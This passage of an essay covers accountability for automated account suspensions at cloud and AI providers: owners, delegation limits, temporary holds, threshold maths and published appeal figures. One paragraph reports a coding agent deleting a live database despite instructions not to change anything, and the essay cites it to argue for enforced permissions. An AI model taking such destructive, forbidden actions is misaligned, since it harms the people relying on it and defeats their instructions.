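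The support agent's position is different because, although customers may shout at the agent, few believe the agent suspended the account. The idea of an "accountability sink", from *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) by former banking regulator Dan Davies, describes this situation better. In Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies defines it as an arrangement that produces a decision that "has no identifiable human being as its owner".

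*Accountability sinks*, by 250bpm, quotes a book's example of an airline gate attendant who tells a passenger that the airline has given away their seat. The attendant can't change this, and company policy forbids passing the complaint to anyone who can. The passenger has nobody they can fairly be angry with. Google's support staff were in much the same position when they told an Antigravity customer that they were "unable to reverse the suspension".

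According to Davies, an accountability sink prevents feedback from the people affected from changing how the system operates. Working Library's *Unaccountability machine* quotes this point along with what Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This law rightly clears the support agent, but taken literally it would also clear an executive who had arranged never to hear about individual cases. Under Thompson's approach, the executive would still have to answer for that arrangement.

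Davies does not want to abolish every sink. He told Salon that a modern economy could not function if individuals took every decision personally, and that people want a judge to follow written law, not a private opinion. Support also needs rules, because if every agent could restore any account, fraudsters would keep calling until they found a sympathetic agent. In Davies's view, the link that most needs rebuilding is the one that carries information from the people affected to those who decide. For the bookkeeping firm, that would mean getting its explanation to the threshold owner within hours.

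A provider should not expect junior staff to repair the link by disobeying. 250bpm also quotes Davies on 440 ground squirrels that arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport in 1999 without import papers. Airport staff followed a government order and put them all through an industrial shredder. The airline, KLM, later said the employees had been formally correct to obey but had made an "assessment mistake". Davies considers it unrealistic to expect people to follow orders 99 times and then rebel on the hundredth.

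### A company can pay without anyone answering

The broken link does not protect the company itself. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website correctly stated that Air Canada did not give the discount after travel. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused a partial refund.

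Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

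The tribunal did not need to find out who had written or approved the chatbot's answers. This makes liability useful to customers, who can seldom identify the right employee. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerns false information given to a consumer. A suspended business would have a different claim, and its contract might limit what it could recover.

The order also did not require anyone at Air Canada to explain how the mistake had happened. Cooper and colleagues distinguish liable parties, who step forward to compensate victims, from accountable ones, who step forward to answer for what they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and so overlook the duties that come with particular roles.

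The provider's lawyers might pay the bookkeeping firm for its nine lost days without the threshold owner ever hearing about it. If the threshold owner instead apologised, explained the mistake and fixed it, the firm would have its answer but might still have lost a month's income.

Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some harms that many people help cause, so a company would have to pay even if nobody could prove it was at fault. The cost would fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. This should encourage providers to be careful, but only if the payments are large enough to matter. A provider that expects few claims might find it cheaper to pay them than to change its suspension threshold.

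### What Britain's Senior Managers Regime adds

Britain has tried to hold individuals in finance responsible, as well as their companies. In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided accountability for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime followed, starting with banks in 2016 and later extending to insurers and most other financial firms.

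A regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm must submit a statement of responsibilities for each one. Banks also keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, which makes it easier to spot an activity that nobody is responsible for. In the bookkeeping firm's case, such a map might have shown that four managers controlled parts of the suspension process but none controlled all of it.

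To hold a senior manager liable under the duty of responsibility, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a requirement and that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned. It must also prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament originally voted to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped this rule before it came into force. Regulators can fine managers, censure them publicly or ban them from senior roles.

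In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' data to a new computer system that then failed, leaving customers unable to get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under a related conduct rule that also requires reasonable steps. The PRA found that Abarca had not made sure the bank properly supervised the supplier running the move, including whether the supplier was ready. The provider's executive, who accepted a summary of the new threshold without asking about mistakes, would face a similar criticism. But Abarca's fine came five years after the failure, too late to help customers who had needed someone to act that week.

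It is harder to tell whether the regime has changed how managers behave in general. In the PRA's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought it was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their regulator and were not compared with similar firms outside the regime. Regulators have punished few senior managers, which could mean that managers have become more careful or that cases are hard to prove. But the regime has made it easier to find the responsible manager, since an investigator can now start from a document that names one.

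The regime does not cover AI companies and cloud providers just because banks and other businesses depend on them. A provider could still voluntarily adopt the regime's most useful parts, and a large customer could ask for them in a contract.

### What a named owner would sign, report and lose

The best owner is the most junior manager who has authority over the rule, the threshold, the reviewers and the route from support. Anyone more junior could not fix the whole process, and someone much more senior would know too little about how it works. If only the chief executive has authority over all four, the provider should give it to someone closer to the work.

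That person would sign a statement such as this:

> I am responsible for every decision by our software or staff to suspend a whole organisation. I can change the threshold, stop automatic suspensions and restore any account. I have read the tests of the current system, including what they show about innocent customers. I have attached my reasons for accepting the remaining errors. When I am away, my named deputy has the same powers.

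The owner would sign again whenever someone changed the rule, model, threshold or review process. The statement addresses both excuses in Thompson's second test, because an owner who has read the test results and can stop the system cannot plead ignorance of what the results show or claim to have had no choice. The threshold owner would also have had to show the 60 innocent accounts to the person signing.

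The provider must decide how widely to publish the owner's name. British senior managers appear on a public register, but someone who suspends criminals' accounts may have reason to fear reprisals. The provider could publish the job title and a way to reach the office, and give the name to its board and to business customers whose contracts require it.

The owner would explain to each wrongly suspended business what went wrong and what the provider had changed. The owner would also give a committee of the board regular figures on wrongful suspensions and on how long businesses waited for access, along with a list of known causes that remained unfixed. The committee should also see how much abuse the system had missed, because otherwise the owner could improve the figures by suspending almost nobody.

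Someone other than the owner should check these reports. Thompson thinks overseers need independence and knowledge, and cites the American agency that regulated offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. The agency also had to promote drilling, and Thompson argues that this would probably have overshadowed safety even without the corruption among its officials. A suspension owner whose bonus depends on reducing fraud has a similar conflict.

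But people who know a system well often share the outlook of those who run it. Thompson therefore suggests adding a body with a different perspective, such as the citizens' council set up after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. A provider could ask former reviewers and representatives of its business customers to examine a sample of suspensions together.

Deciding what the owner should lose is harder, because punishment can encourage people to hide mistakes. 250bpm recounts a 1991 collision at Los Angeles airport that killed 35 people. The controller, Robin Lee Wascher, realised she had cleared a plane to land on an occupied runway, and told her supervisor. Nobody punished her. 250bpm argues her honesty helped to expose wider problems at the airport, and that punishing her would have made other controllers less willing to take responsibility.

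The owner should therefore lose nothing over a wrongful suspension that happened despite reasonable care, provided the owner reports it promptly and restores the account. The board should set the penalties in advance and reserve them for neglect and concealment. If the system suspended the bookkeeping firm because of a known problem, the owner would lose the power to suspend similar businesses automatically until the provider had fixed the problem. If the owner had let the problem continue without a good reason, the board would also withhold a stated part of the owner's bonus. An owner who signed without reading the tests, or who gave the committee false figures, would lose the job.

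These penalties are fair only if the owner has the powers listed in the statement. Without them, the owner, like the reviewer, would be blamed for wrongful suspensions they could not prevent. If the owner asks for more reviewers or a higher threshold and a superior refuses, the owner should record the request and the reason for the refusal. The superior would then have to answer to the committee for any wrongful suspensions that the change would have prevented.

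## Deciding how much power to delegate: the comparison with a new employee

An owner who is accountable for every suspension has to decide which ones the software may carry out alone, and a written rule that settles this is a delegation limit. One way to set the limit is to ask what a manager would let a new employee do. No sensible manager would give someone the power to cut off any customer alone on their first day, with nobody able to reverse the decision. A provider gives new software roughly that power if it turns on automatic suspensions for every account and nobody has the authority to override them.

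A provider can add human review before a suspension without adding a way to reverse it afterward. Pantheon, which hosts websites, suspends accounts only after its security team has thoroughly reviewed them, according to Pantheon's *Account Suspension*. But the loss of access is then permanent, and the company warns customers that its support team "cannot review or reverse" the decision. At GitLab, which hosts software projects, support staff can file a reinstatement request in a disputed case, and a member of the security team reviews it within 24 hours, according to GitLab's *Locked, Blocked and Banned Accounts*.

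Real managers sometimes fall short of the standard too. IT Business Edge recalls a Twitter worker who disabled President Trump's account, apparently without realising whose it was. The worker was leaving the company rather than new to it, but Twitter had evidently let one person disable a head of state's account without anyone else's approval.

Management writers compare AI agents, which carry out tasks such as issuing refunds, with new staff. *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members* (Telang, Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) advises companies to give each agent a role, a defined scope of authority and clear rules for escalating cases. i4cp's *Onboard an AI Agent Like an Intern* recommends limited access at first and a human owner responsible for the agent's performance.

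This advice mainly protects the company that uses the agent. If an agent refunds too much, the company loses the money, so it has a strong reason to tighten the limit. A provider bears little of the loss from a wrongful suspension, so it has less reason to supervise its software closely, which makes a written limit more necessary.

### Turning a manager's precautions into rules

| What a manager does with a new employee | The rule for an automated system |
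|---|---|
| Gives them narrow authority | The software can issue warnings and brief, narrow blocks, and its permissions prevent anything wider |
| Checks their decisions before they take effect | The software recommends a suspension and a person decides |
| Requires a second signature for large accounts | Two people must approve an organisation-wide suspension of a dependent business |
| Keeps records of their decisions | The provider stores the evidence, score, threshold and software version, and the name of anyone who approved the decision |
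| Widens their authority after a good record | The owner extends the limit to one kind of decision at a time, after testing the software on that kind |
| Removes their authority after a bad record | After a set number of wrongful suspensions, that kind of decision goes back to staff |

Limits on an AI system's authority have to be built into its software permissions, because the system may not follow an instruction. Telang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything. They also imagine a customer-service worker who may refund up to $500. The company's system blocks anything larger, but an agent using a shared login with broad access might pay out $5,000 in one step.

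Their solution is to put ordinary, predictable software between the agent and the company's records. The agent proposes an action, and that software checks it against fixed rules before carrying it out. For suspensions, one rule could be to send the case to a person if the account has more than one user. The classifier might still misread the bookkeeping firm's invoices, but that mistake alone could no longer lock out twelve people.

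Supervision can start before the software has any power. Workday's *Deploying Agents Without Onboarding Them Is A Critical Mistake* recommends a "shadow mode", in which an agent drafts emails without sending them and staff compare the drafts with what a person sent. After launch, a person approves every action at first, and managers move to spot checks as the agent proves reliable. Workday sells business software, so it has an interest in companies adopting agents, but the method suits suspensions. A provider could record what a new classifier would have done while reviewers decide the same cases without seeing its answers.

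Workday suggests treating the first 30 days as probation. That may be enough for emails, but organisation-wide suspensions are much rarer. If the software recommended 100 of them and reviewers found no mistakes, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. A good record on one kind of account is also weak evidence about another, so the software's correct removal of a million day-old spam accounts does not justify letting it suspend a payroll company.

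A provider also never has to give its software more power. Telang and colleagues describe an "autonomy ladder" that runs from drafting text, through proposing actions for a person to confirm, to acting alone within narrow limits. They point out that many effective deployments stay on the lower rungs by design.

### Delegating the task but keeping the responsibility

When an employee wrongs someone in the course of their work, courts in Britain, the United States and many other countries can make the employer pay, even if the employer was not at fault. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. One common justification is that the employer profits from the work and is well placed to control its risks. That reasoning applies at least as well to software, since a provider chooses its software and can change it quickly.

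The legal rule is harder to apply to software because it normally requires a wrong by the employee, and the law does not treat software as a person who can commit one. A suspended business would usually have to show that the provider itself broke the contract or was careless, as Moffatt did with Air Canada.

A manager who delegates a task still answers for it. Britain's financial regulators have made this an enforceable rule for senior managers, who must take reasonable steps to delegate to an appropriate person and to oversee the work effectively. A suspension owner could accept the same two duties. The duty to delegate appropriately would require testing the software on business accounts before letting it suspend businesses, and the duty to oversee would require continuing to check its decisions after launch.

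Thinking of software as an employee can obscure who is responsible for its decisions. In research described by Fortune (2026), people treated AI agents as tools, interns, service providers, teammates or experts, and each view brought different expectations about supervision and accountability. Someone who uses a tool remains responsible for the result, but staff who see the software as a colleague may find it easier to tell a customer that "the system" made the decision. The comparison with an employee helps a provider decide how closely to supervise the software, but when a customer asks who is responsible, the provider should treat the software as a tool.

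### Where software differs from an employee

A new employee who mistakes invoices for stolen data might suspend three bookkeepers before a colleague objects, but a classifier with the same flaw could suspend every bookkeeper on the platform overnight. The provider therefore needs to limit how many accounts the software can suspend, as well as what kinds of decision it can make. If the provider normally suspends 20 organisations a day, the software could stop at 40 and call the owner.

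A real wave of attacks would also reach that cap, so the provider should not switch off enforcement altogether. The software could keep blocking individual suspicious actions while someone works out whether the surge comes from criminals or from a fault. Engineers can limit the damage by trying a new rule on 1% of accounts first.

However, an automated system's mistakes are easier to undo because it applies the same rule repeatedly. A manager who discovers one bad decision by an employee may struggle to find the others. If the provider has kept good records, its engineers can search for every account that the same rule suspended and restore them together, much as Google restored its Antigravity users in bulk.

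Software also works too fast for anyone to supervise it by watching. A spot check the next morning may find a wrongful suspension only after the business has lost a night's work. That is acceptable if the loss is small and the provider can put it right. Otherwise, a person has to approve the decision before it takes effect, or the provider has to give the customer time to respond.

An employee who could lose their job, or who would be ashamed of a bad mistake, has a reason to pause before cutting off a hospital. Software pauses only if engineers build in a check, such as a rule that a person must confirm any suspension of an account with many users. Taking power away from faulty software protects customers but punishes no one, so the consequences have to fall on its owner.

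An employee's good record is also a better guide to future behavior than an AI system's. Telang and colleagues warn that an AI system that passes its tests today may behave differently tomorrow if someone updates the model, changes its instructions or adds new data. A provider that makes such a change has in effect hired someone new, and the new version should not have the old one's authority until it has passed the same tests. Retesting need not take long, because engineers can run last year's disputed cases through the new version far faster than a new employee could work through them.

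The strongest reason to delegate more is that software may do the job better than people. Two reviewers may disagree about the same upload, while a classifier with fixed settings will normally give it the same score every time, though language models can give slightly different answers to the same request. If tests show that the software makes fewer mistakes than reviewers on some kind of account, leaving those cases to reviewers alone would lead to more wrongful suspensions.

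Even then, a reviewer can help by making different mistakes from the software. If 2% of the suspensions the software recommends are wrongful and a reviewer would catch half of those, requiring both to agree would reduce the share to 1% of recommendations. It would also take longer and let some abusers go. That is probably worthwhile for a business with 60 employees, provided the reviewer actually examines the case, but it may not be for a spam account. Anthropic told Belo that its staff had validated the system's findings, and it still had to restore the accounts.

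### What Google Cloud changed in 2018

Google Cloud has already tried several of these precautions. On June 28, 2018, it suspended a customer that used its services to monitor hundreds of wind turbines and scores of solar plants in eight countries. The customer, who wrote about it anonymously, found the support chat switched off and no phone number. In an email, Google asked for a photo of the credit card and the cardholder's government ID, and threatened to delete the project if it did not receive them within three days. The customer asked what would have happened if the cardholder, the company's chief financial officer, had been on leave.

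Google restored the account in less than an hour. The customer blamed a machine, but Google said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that its automated systems had flagged the account and that it had suspended services "after human review". At least one person had therefore looked at the case and failed to stop the mistake.

Google Cloud announced its response on July 18 in *Improving our account management policies to better support customers* (2018). It would stop automatically suspending established customers for suspected fraud if they had set up offline payment. Established customers who paid online would get a warning and five days to fix the problem, according to The Register's *Google Cloud Platform reins in bot-driven account suspensions* (2018). For everyone else, a second person would review the case before any suspension.

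Google also promised to change who had the authority to suspend accounts, to retrain the teams that reviewed them, and to offer 24-hour chat to customers who received a notice. The three-day deadline turned out to be an error in the email. The policy gave customers 30 days before Google removed anything.

These changes resemble what a careful manager would do, except that a manager gives an employee more authority once the employee has a good record, while Google gave customers more protection once the customers had one. That makes sense for fraud, because a long payment history is evidence that the card is not stolen, but it is a poor measure of how much a customer depends on Google. A start-up in its first month may rely on Google for everything and still get the weakest protection. Google partly recognised this problem. 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay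 suspensions, increasing support* quotes a promise to help new customers grow safely while they build up a history.

The evidence does not show that Google broke these promises when it suspended Railway in 2026. The exemptions covered suspected fraud, whereas TechRadar linked the 2026 suspensions to abuse such as cryptocurrency mining. It is also unclear whether Railway paid in a way that would have qualified. Google may also have changed its policy by then. Google Cloud's current published suspension guidelines include neither the exemptions nor the second review, although Google could still apply them internally.

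If Railway's report is accurate, any protection that remained from 2018 did not stop an automated action from taking a large, established customer offline without warning. This incident doesn't show whether the 2018 changes reduced wrongful suspensions overall, and only Google has the figures from before and after.

### Stopping abuse in seconds

A provider could object that there is no time for a second signature when an intruder is using a customer's account to send thousands of phishing emails. Google normally warns Google Cloud customers before suspending a project, but it reserves the right to act without warning if a violation creates "an emergency security issue".

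The need for speed justifies stopping the emails, but not locking out the whole business until someone hears an appeal. The software can instead impose a temporary hold, which blocks access for a short, fixed time while a person investigates. The hold can also be narrow, affecting only one function or one user.

The rules described in Green Dot's *Mitigating Fraud* let the American bank decline a suspicious transaction in real time, but place a block only in some cases. Blocks can still catch innocent people. MarTech's *When AI decisions create customer friction* describes how a card issuer's fraud software shut off the writer's credit card at a petrol pump after it was used in two states within 24 hours. The writer paid with another card. A business that depends on a provider may have no alternative, so the provider has to be more careful about what it blocks and for how long.

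Suppose there is a 90% chance that an account is sending phishing emails, which do $1,000 of harm an hour, and no reviewer can look at the case for an hour. Suspending the account now instead of waiting prevents an expected $900 of harm. But there is a 10% chance that the account belongs to an innocent business, which would lose $500 for every hour it was suspended.

| Automatic measure | Loss if the business is innocent | Expected loss (10% chance) | Expected harm prevented |
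|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension until an appeal succeeds after three days | $36,000 | $3,600 | $900 |
| Hold on the whole account for one hour | $500 | $50 | $900 |
| Hold on outgoing email for one hour, costing the business $50 | $50 | $5 | $900 |

The three-day suspension does four times as much expected harm as it prevents. Most of the improvement comes from the quick review, and narrowing the hold helps further. The provider can therefore act within seconds, as long as a person reviews the case within the hour.

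A hold also needs a deadline. If it continues until someone reviews it, a backlog can turn it into a suspension that nobody decided to impose. The software should lift the hold at the deadline unless a reviewer has extended it and recorded a reason, and it should not be able to reimpose the hold on the same evidence. Some abusers will get back in when the review team is overloaded, but that risk gives the provider a reason to hire enough reviewers.

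The customer can often help end the abuse if the provider lets it. In *What if Gmail went down for 7+ days*, a post on Google's developer forum, an ecommerce business complained that Google had locked the project containing its internal operations system, so it could no longer check its logs or make further repairs. A provider could confirm an administrator's identity, then leave the logs open and let the administrator replace stolen passwords and keys.

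Other parts of the service can often keep running as well. cPanel's *Account Suspension Versus Bandwidth Limiting and Account Termination* explains how one widely used hosting program separates these three measures. When a hosting company suspends an account, the program still allows email delivery and forwarding. On Google Cloud, if Google disables one project owner's personal account, the project keeps running as long as it has another active owner. The bookkeeping firm's provider could likewise have blocked the upload of 300 invoices, or at most the employee who sent them, and let the other eleven people keep working.

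When a customer complains that a British bank froze an account or blocked a payment, the Financial Ombudsman Service checks whether the bank acted proportionately and how it tried to support the customer, according to the service's *Frozen accounts and blocked payments*. A provider could ask the same questions about its own holds, even though no ombudsman requires it to.

### A delegation table

How much the software may do alone should depend on how serious the suspected abuse is, how easily the provider can reverse the measure and how much the customer depends on the service. The time limits below are starting points. A provider should adjust them once it knows how quickly its reviewers work and how much its customers lose.

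| Measure | Can the provider reverse it? | Ordinary account | Dependent business | Dependent business with serious abuse under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Yes | Software alone | Software alone | Software alone, together with a hold |
| Hold on one function or user | Yes, with little lasting loss | Software alone, for up to 24 hours | Software alone, for up to four hours, with an alert to a reviewer and the customer's administrators | Software alone, for up to four hours; a reviewer may extend it |
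| Hold on the whole account | Access, but not lost work | Software alone, for up to 24 hours | Not allowed | Software alone, for up to one hour, and only if no narrower hold would stop the abuse |
| Suspension | Access, but not lost income or customers | Software alone after a good record, with spot checks | Two people, after trying to reach the customer | Two people, who may contact the customer afterwards |
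| Termination or deletion of data | Often not | One person, after the time for appeals | The owner, after any appeal and a chance to export data | The same, because a suspension has already stopped the abuse |

Termination is never urgent, so software does not need the power to impose it. But a provider can also delete a customer's data by letting time pass. Google Cloud marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and fully deletes it about 30 days later, although it deletes some stored data much sooner. Before any such deadline, someone should check that the customer received the notice and that no appeal is still pending.

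To apply the table, a provider has to know which customers depend on its service. It can guess reasonably well from the number of users, the amount of live traffic and whether the customer's own clients use the service. It could also invite businesses to register as dependent and supply an emergency contact. Criminals would register too, and others would try to hijack registered accounts, so registration should protect a business from automatic suspension but not from narrow holds.

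The table also depends on a reviewer being on duty. The bookkeeping firm uploaded its invoices on a Sunday evening, when a small provider might have nobody available. During those hours, the provider should not let the software hold a dependent business's whole account unless the provider can wake someone with the authority to lift the hold.

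## Setting the threshold and measuring wrongful suspensions

A delegation limit defines which suspensions software may carry out or recommend, but someone still has to choose the score at which it does so. That choice largely determines how many innocent customers the provider will suspend, and the provider can estimate that number before turning the system on.

### Why a good detector can suspend mostly innocent businesses

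A hypothetical provider has 1,000,000 consumer accounts, and 1% of them break its rules. That 1% is the base rate. The provider's detector catches 90% of the abusers and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the innocent accounts, and the software suspends every account the detector flags. It therefore suspends 9,000 of the 10,000 abusers, but also 4,950 of the 990,000 innocent accounts. Only 65% of the suspended accounts broke the rules, a percentage known as the detector's precision.

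Next, the provider applies the same detector to its 100,000 business accounts, of which only 0.1% are abusive.

| Invented example | Consumer accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Abusers | 10,000 | 100 |
| Abusers suspended | 9,000 | 90 |
| Innocent accounts suspended | 4,950 | about 500 |
| Precision | 65% | 15% |

The detector works as well as before, but about 85% of the businesses it suspends are innocent because so few businesses are abusers. An executive who hears that the software leaves 99.5% of innocent businesses alone might approve it at once. To judge it properly, the executive needs to see the precision for businesses separately. Pooling the two groups would give a precision of 63% and hide the problem.

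Base rates also change. If a wave of fraud raised the share of business accounts that were abusive to 1%, precision among businesses would rise to 65%, then fall again when the wave passed. The bookkeeping firm's provider lowered its threshold during such a wave. An emergency change like that should expire automatically unless someone renews it.

### How one flag can suspend sixty people

The risk grows if the provider suspends a whole organisation whenever the detector flags one of its users. Suppose the detector has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each innocent user, and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags nobody in a company of *n* people is 0.995 to the power of *n*. A 12-person company has a 6% chance of a wrongful suspension, a company of 60 has a 26% chance, and a company of 110 has a 42% chance. Belo had just over 60 accounts and the agricultural firm had 110 by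 one count, although there is no evidence that Anthropic suspended either under such a rule.

In practice the errors would not be independent, because colleagues do similar work. A detector that misreads one bookkeeper's invoices will probably misread a colleague's. The errors then fall on fewer companies, so the chance of at least one false flag at a company of 60 is lower than 26%. But an affected company will have several users flagged at once, which can look like organised abuse.

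Requiring flags on two users before suspending everyone would cut the risk of wrongful suspension for a company of 60 from 26% to about 4% if errors were independent. The rule helps much less if errors cluster within the company. It is safer to judge the organisation separately, by looking at how much of its activity seems abusive and whether its line of work could explain the flags.

### Where to put the threshold

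To choose a threshold, the provider has to compare two possible losses. Let *W* be the cost of wrongly suspending an innocent customer, and *H* the harm an abuser would do if the provider left the account active. If the probability that the account is abusive is *p*, suspending it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and leaving it active has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Suspension is the better choice only when

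*p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

If a wrongful suspension would cost a consumer $20, and a spammer would do $80 of harm before a reviewer looked at the account, the threshold is 20 / (20 + 80), or 20%. A provider using that threshold would suspend some people who are probably innocent, because the formula includes losses but not fairness. It could reasonably set a minimum threshold of 50%, so that it never suspends anyone who is more likely to be innocent than guilty.

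For a business, the formula gives the opposite result. In the earlier phishing example, a three-day suspension would cost an innocent business $36,000, while an abuser would do $1,000 of harm in the hour before a reviewer was free. The threshold for suspension is therefore 36,000 / 37,000, or 97%. A one-hour hold would cost an innocent business only $500, so its threshold is 33%. The 90% chance of abuse in that example justifies the hold but not the suspension.

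A threshold of 97% is very hard to meet when abuse is rare. For 97% of the suspended businesses to be guilty at a base rate of 0.1%, the detector could flag no more than about one innocent business in 40,000. The detector in the example flags one in 200. A provider is unlikely to close that gap by adjusting the software alone, so it needs people to gather more evidence before it suspends a business.

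When the business bears the loss, a wrongful suspension might cost the provider only $400 in refunds and staff time. If the provider uses that figure for *W*, the threshold falls from 97% to 29%, and the software will suspend businesses that have a 71% chance of being innocent.

The provider may also underestimate *H*, since the victims of phishing are usually other people. If it counted only $100 of that harm, its threshold would rise to 80%. The two mistakes shift the threshold in opposite directions, but they won't necessarily cancel out. The provider should therefore write down the values it uses for *W* and *H*, and ask business customers what an hour without access would cost them. It could also promise compensation for wrongful suspensions, so that it bears some of the customers' loss.

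Before using a classifier's score as *p* in the formula, the provider has to calibrate it by checking how often accounts with similar scores turn out to be abusive. The bookkeeping firm's upload scored 0.86, but the chance of abuse was not necessarily 86%. The provider should calibrate scores for businesses separately because their base rate of abuse is different.

The threshold owner in that case had the necessary evidence. Of the 200 business accounts that the lower threshold would newly catch, 60 had broken no rule, so the chance of abuse in that range was about 70%. The decision was about these 200 accounts, and the overall precision could easily have hidden how many of them were innocent. If the old threshold had caught 800 businesses with a precision of 98%, adding the 200 would have lowered the overall precision only to 92%.

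### What Anthropic's figures reveal

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. The table combines its three half-yearly reports from January 2025 to June 2026, with percentages calculated from its rounded totals. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed.

| | Jan–June 2025 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
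| Bans | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturn rate | 2.9% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its appeals staff may have become better at finding them. It may also have banned different kinds of customers. The totals are consistent with any of these explanations, and Anthropic did not publish an explanation with them.

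The figures also don't show how many bans were wrongful. There would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans in the first half of 2026 if the 10.6% overturn rate applied to every ban, but 42,000 if the only wrongful bans were the ones Anthropic overturned. The true number could be between these two or outside that range.

Appeals are hard to use as a measure of wrongful suspensions, mainly because the customers who appeal are not a random sample of those suspended. A spammer with a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal each suspension, so innocent customers are probably overrepresented among appeals. This would make the overturn rate higher than the true error rate. But some innocent customers never appeal, and reviewers reject some valid appeals, so the count of overturned suspensions misses those mistakes. A provider may also restore customers who did break a rule, as Google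 did with its Antigravity users.

The tendency to appeal can vary widely between types of violation. In the first half of 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut off about 1.95 million people or organisations in the EU from part of its services for "account integrity" violations, and complaints amounted to about 1% of that number (Meta, 2025). For "unacceptable business practices", complaints amounted to 30% of the cut-offs. An overturn rate that combines these groups depends heavily on which of them appeals more often.

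A dependent business would learn even less from Anthropic's ban totals, because they do not separate businesses from consumers or make clear whether suspending a company with 60 users counts as one ban or 60. Even if Anthropic had wrongly banned 1,000 business accounts in the first half of 2026, those bans would make up less than 0.01% of the total.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta publish

OpenAI publishes less information about suspensions. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests for data and reports of child sexual abuse material, but has no totals for bans, appeals or overturned bans. OpenAI also reports on moderation and complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT and several other products, not the API that businesses build on. OpenAI also records warnings under a heading for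 suspended service, grouping customers who kept access with those who lost it.

Anthropic's equivalent, the *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), is also narrow, covering only the parts of the Claude.ai chat service that fall under the Act.

Google says it suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025 and cut incorrect suspensions by 80% (*Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, 2026). Neither this announcement nor Google's *We've significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions* gives the number of incorrect suspensions before the cut. PPC Land (2025) reported that Google suspended 39.2 million advertisers in 2024. If 5% of those suspensions were wrongful, an 80% cut would leave about 390,000 a year, or about 39,000 if only 0.5% were.

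EU law requires providers to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Until July 2025, providers could largely choose how to measure these. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) stated that Google had overturned 0.17% of its fully automated decisions about ads after human review, but not how many decisions people had reviewed. If they reviewed only a few, the figure would be low even if the software had made many mistakes.

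Google Shopping's reversal rate varies widely depending on whether it is calculated from all automated decisions or only from closed appeals. Customers appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated decisions, and Google overturned fewer than 0.05% of all such decisions. Among the appeals it closed, it overturned the decision in 71%. The table compares these figures with those for Anthropic's bans and for Meta's account terminations in the EU.

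| Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all decisions reversed after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: bans, Jan–June 2026 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |
| Facebook: whole accounts terminated, Jan–June 2025 | 3.5% | 23% | 0.8% |
| Facebook and Instagram: partial loss of service, Jan–June 2025 | 2.6% | 62% | 1.6% |
| Google Shopping: automated moderation, Jan–June 2025 | under 0.07% | 71% of closed appeals | under 0.05% |

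The row on partial loss of service is the closest measure of harm to businesses because it includes advertising accounts. But Meta explains that the category also covers groups, pages and other restrictions, so the 62% is not an overturn rate for businesses alone. Some complaints and reversals concern decisions made in earlier periods.

Meta's report also gave an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1%, the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed. Meta warned that not all reversals correct errors and that it does not reverse every error, but it considered the rate a rough guide to accuracy.

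Overturn rates also vary widely between platforms. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a study by the Danish government centre Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, compared complaints to eight social media platforms in the second half of 2025. LinkedIn wholly or partly reversed its decision in 69% of complaints, Facebook in 30% and X in 6%. But three-quarters of the complaints to X never reached a decision, and its overturn rate among those that did would be about 24%. A provider can therefore lower its apparent overturn rate by leaving appeals unanswered.

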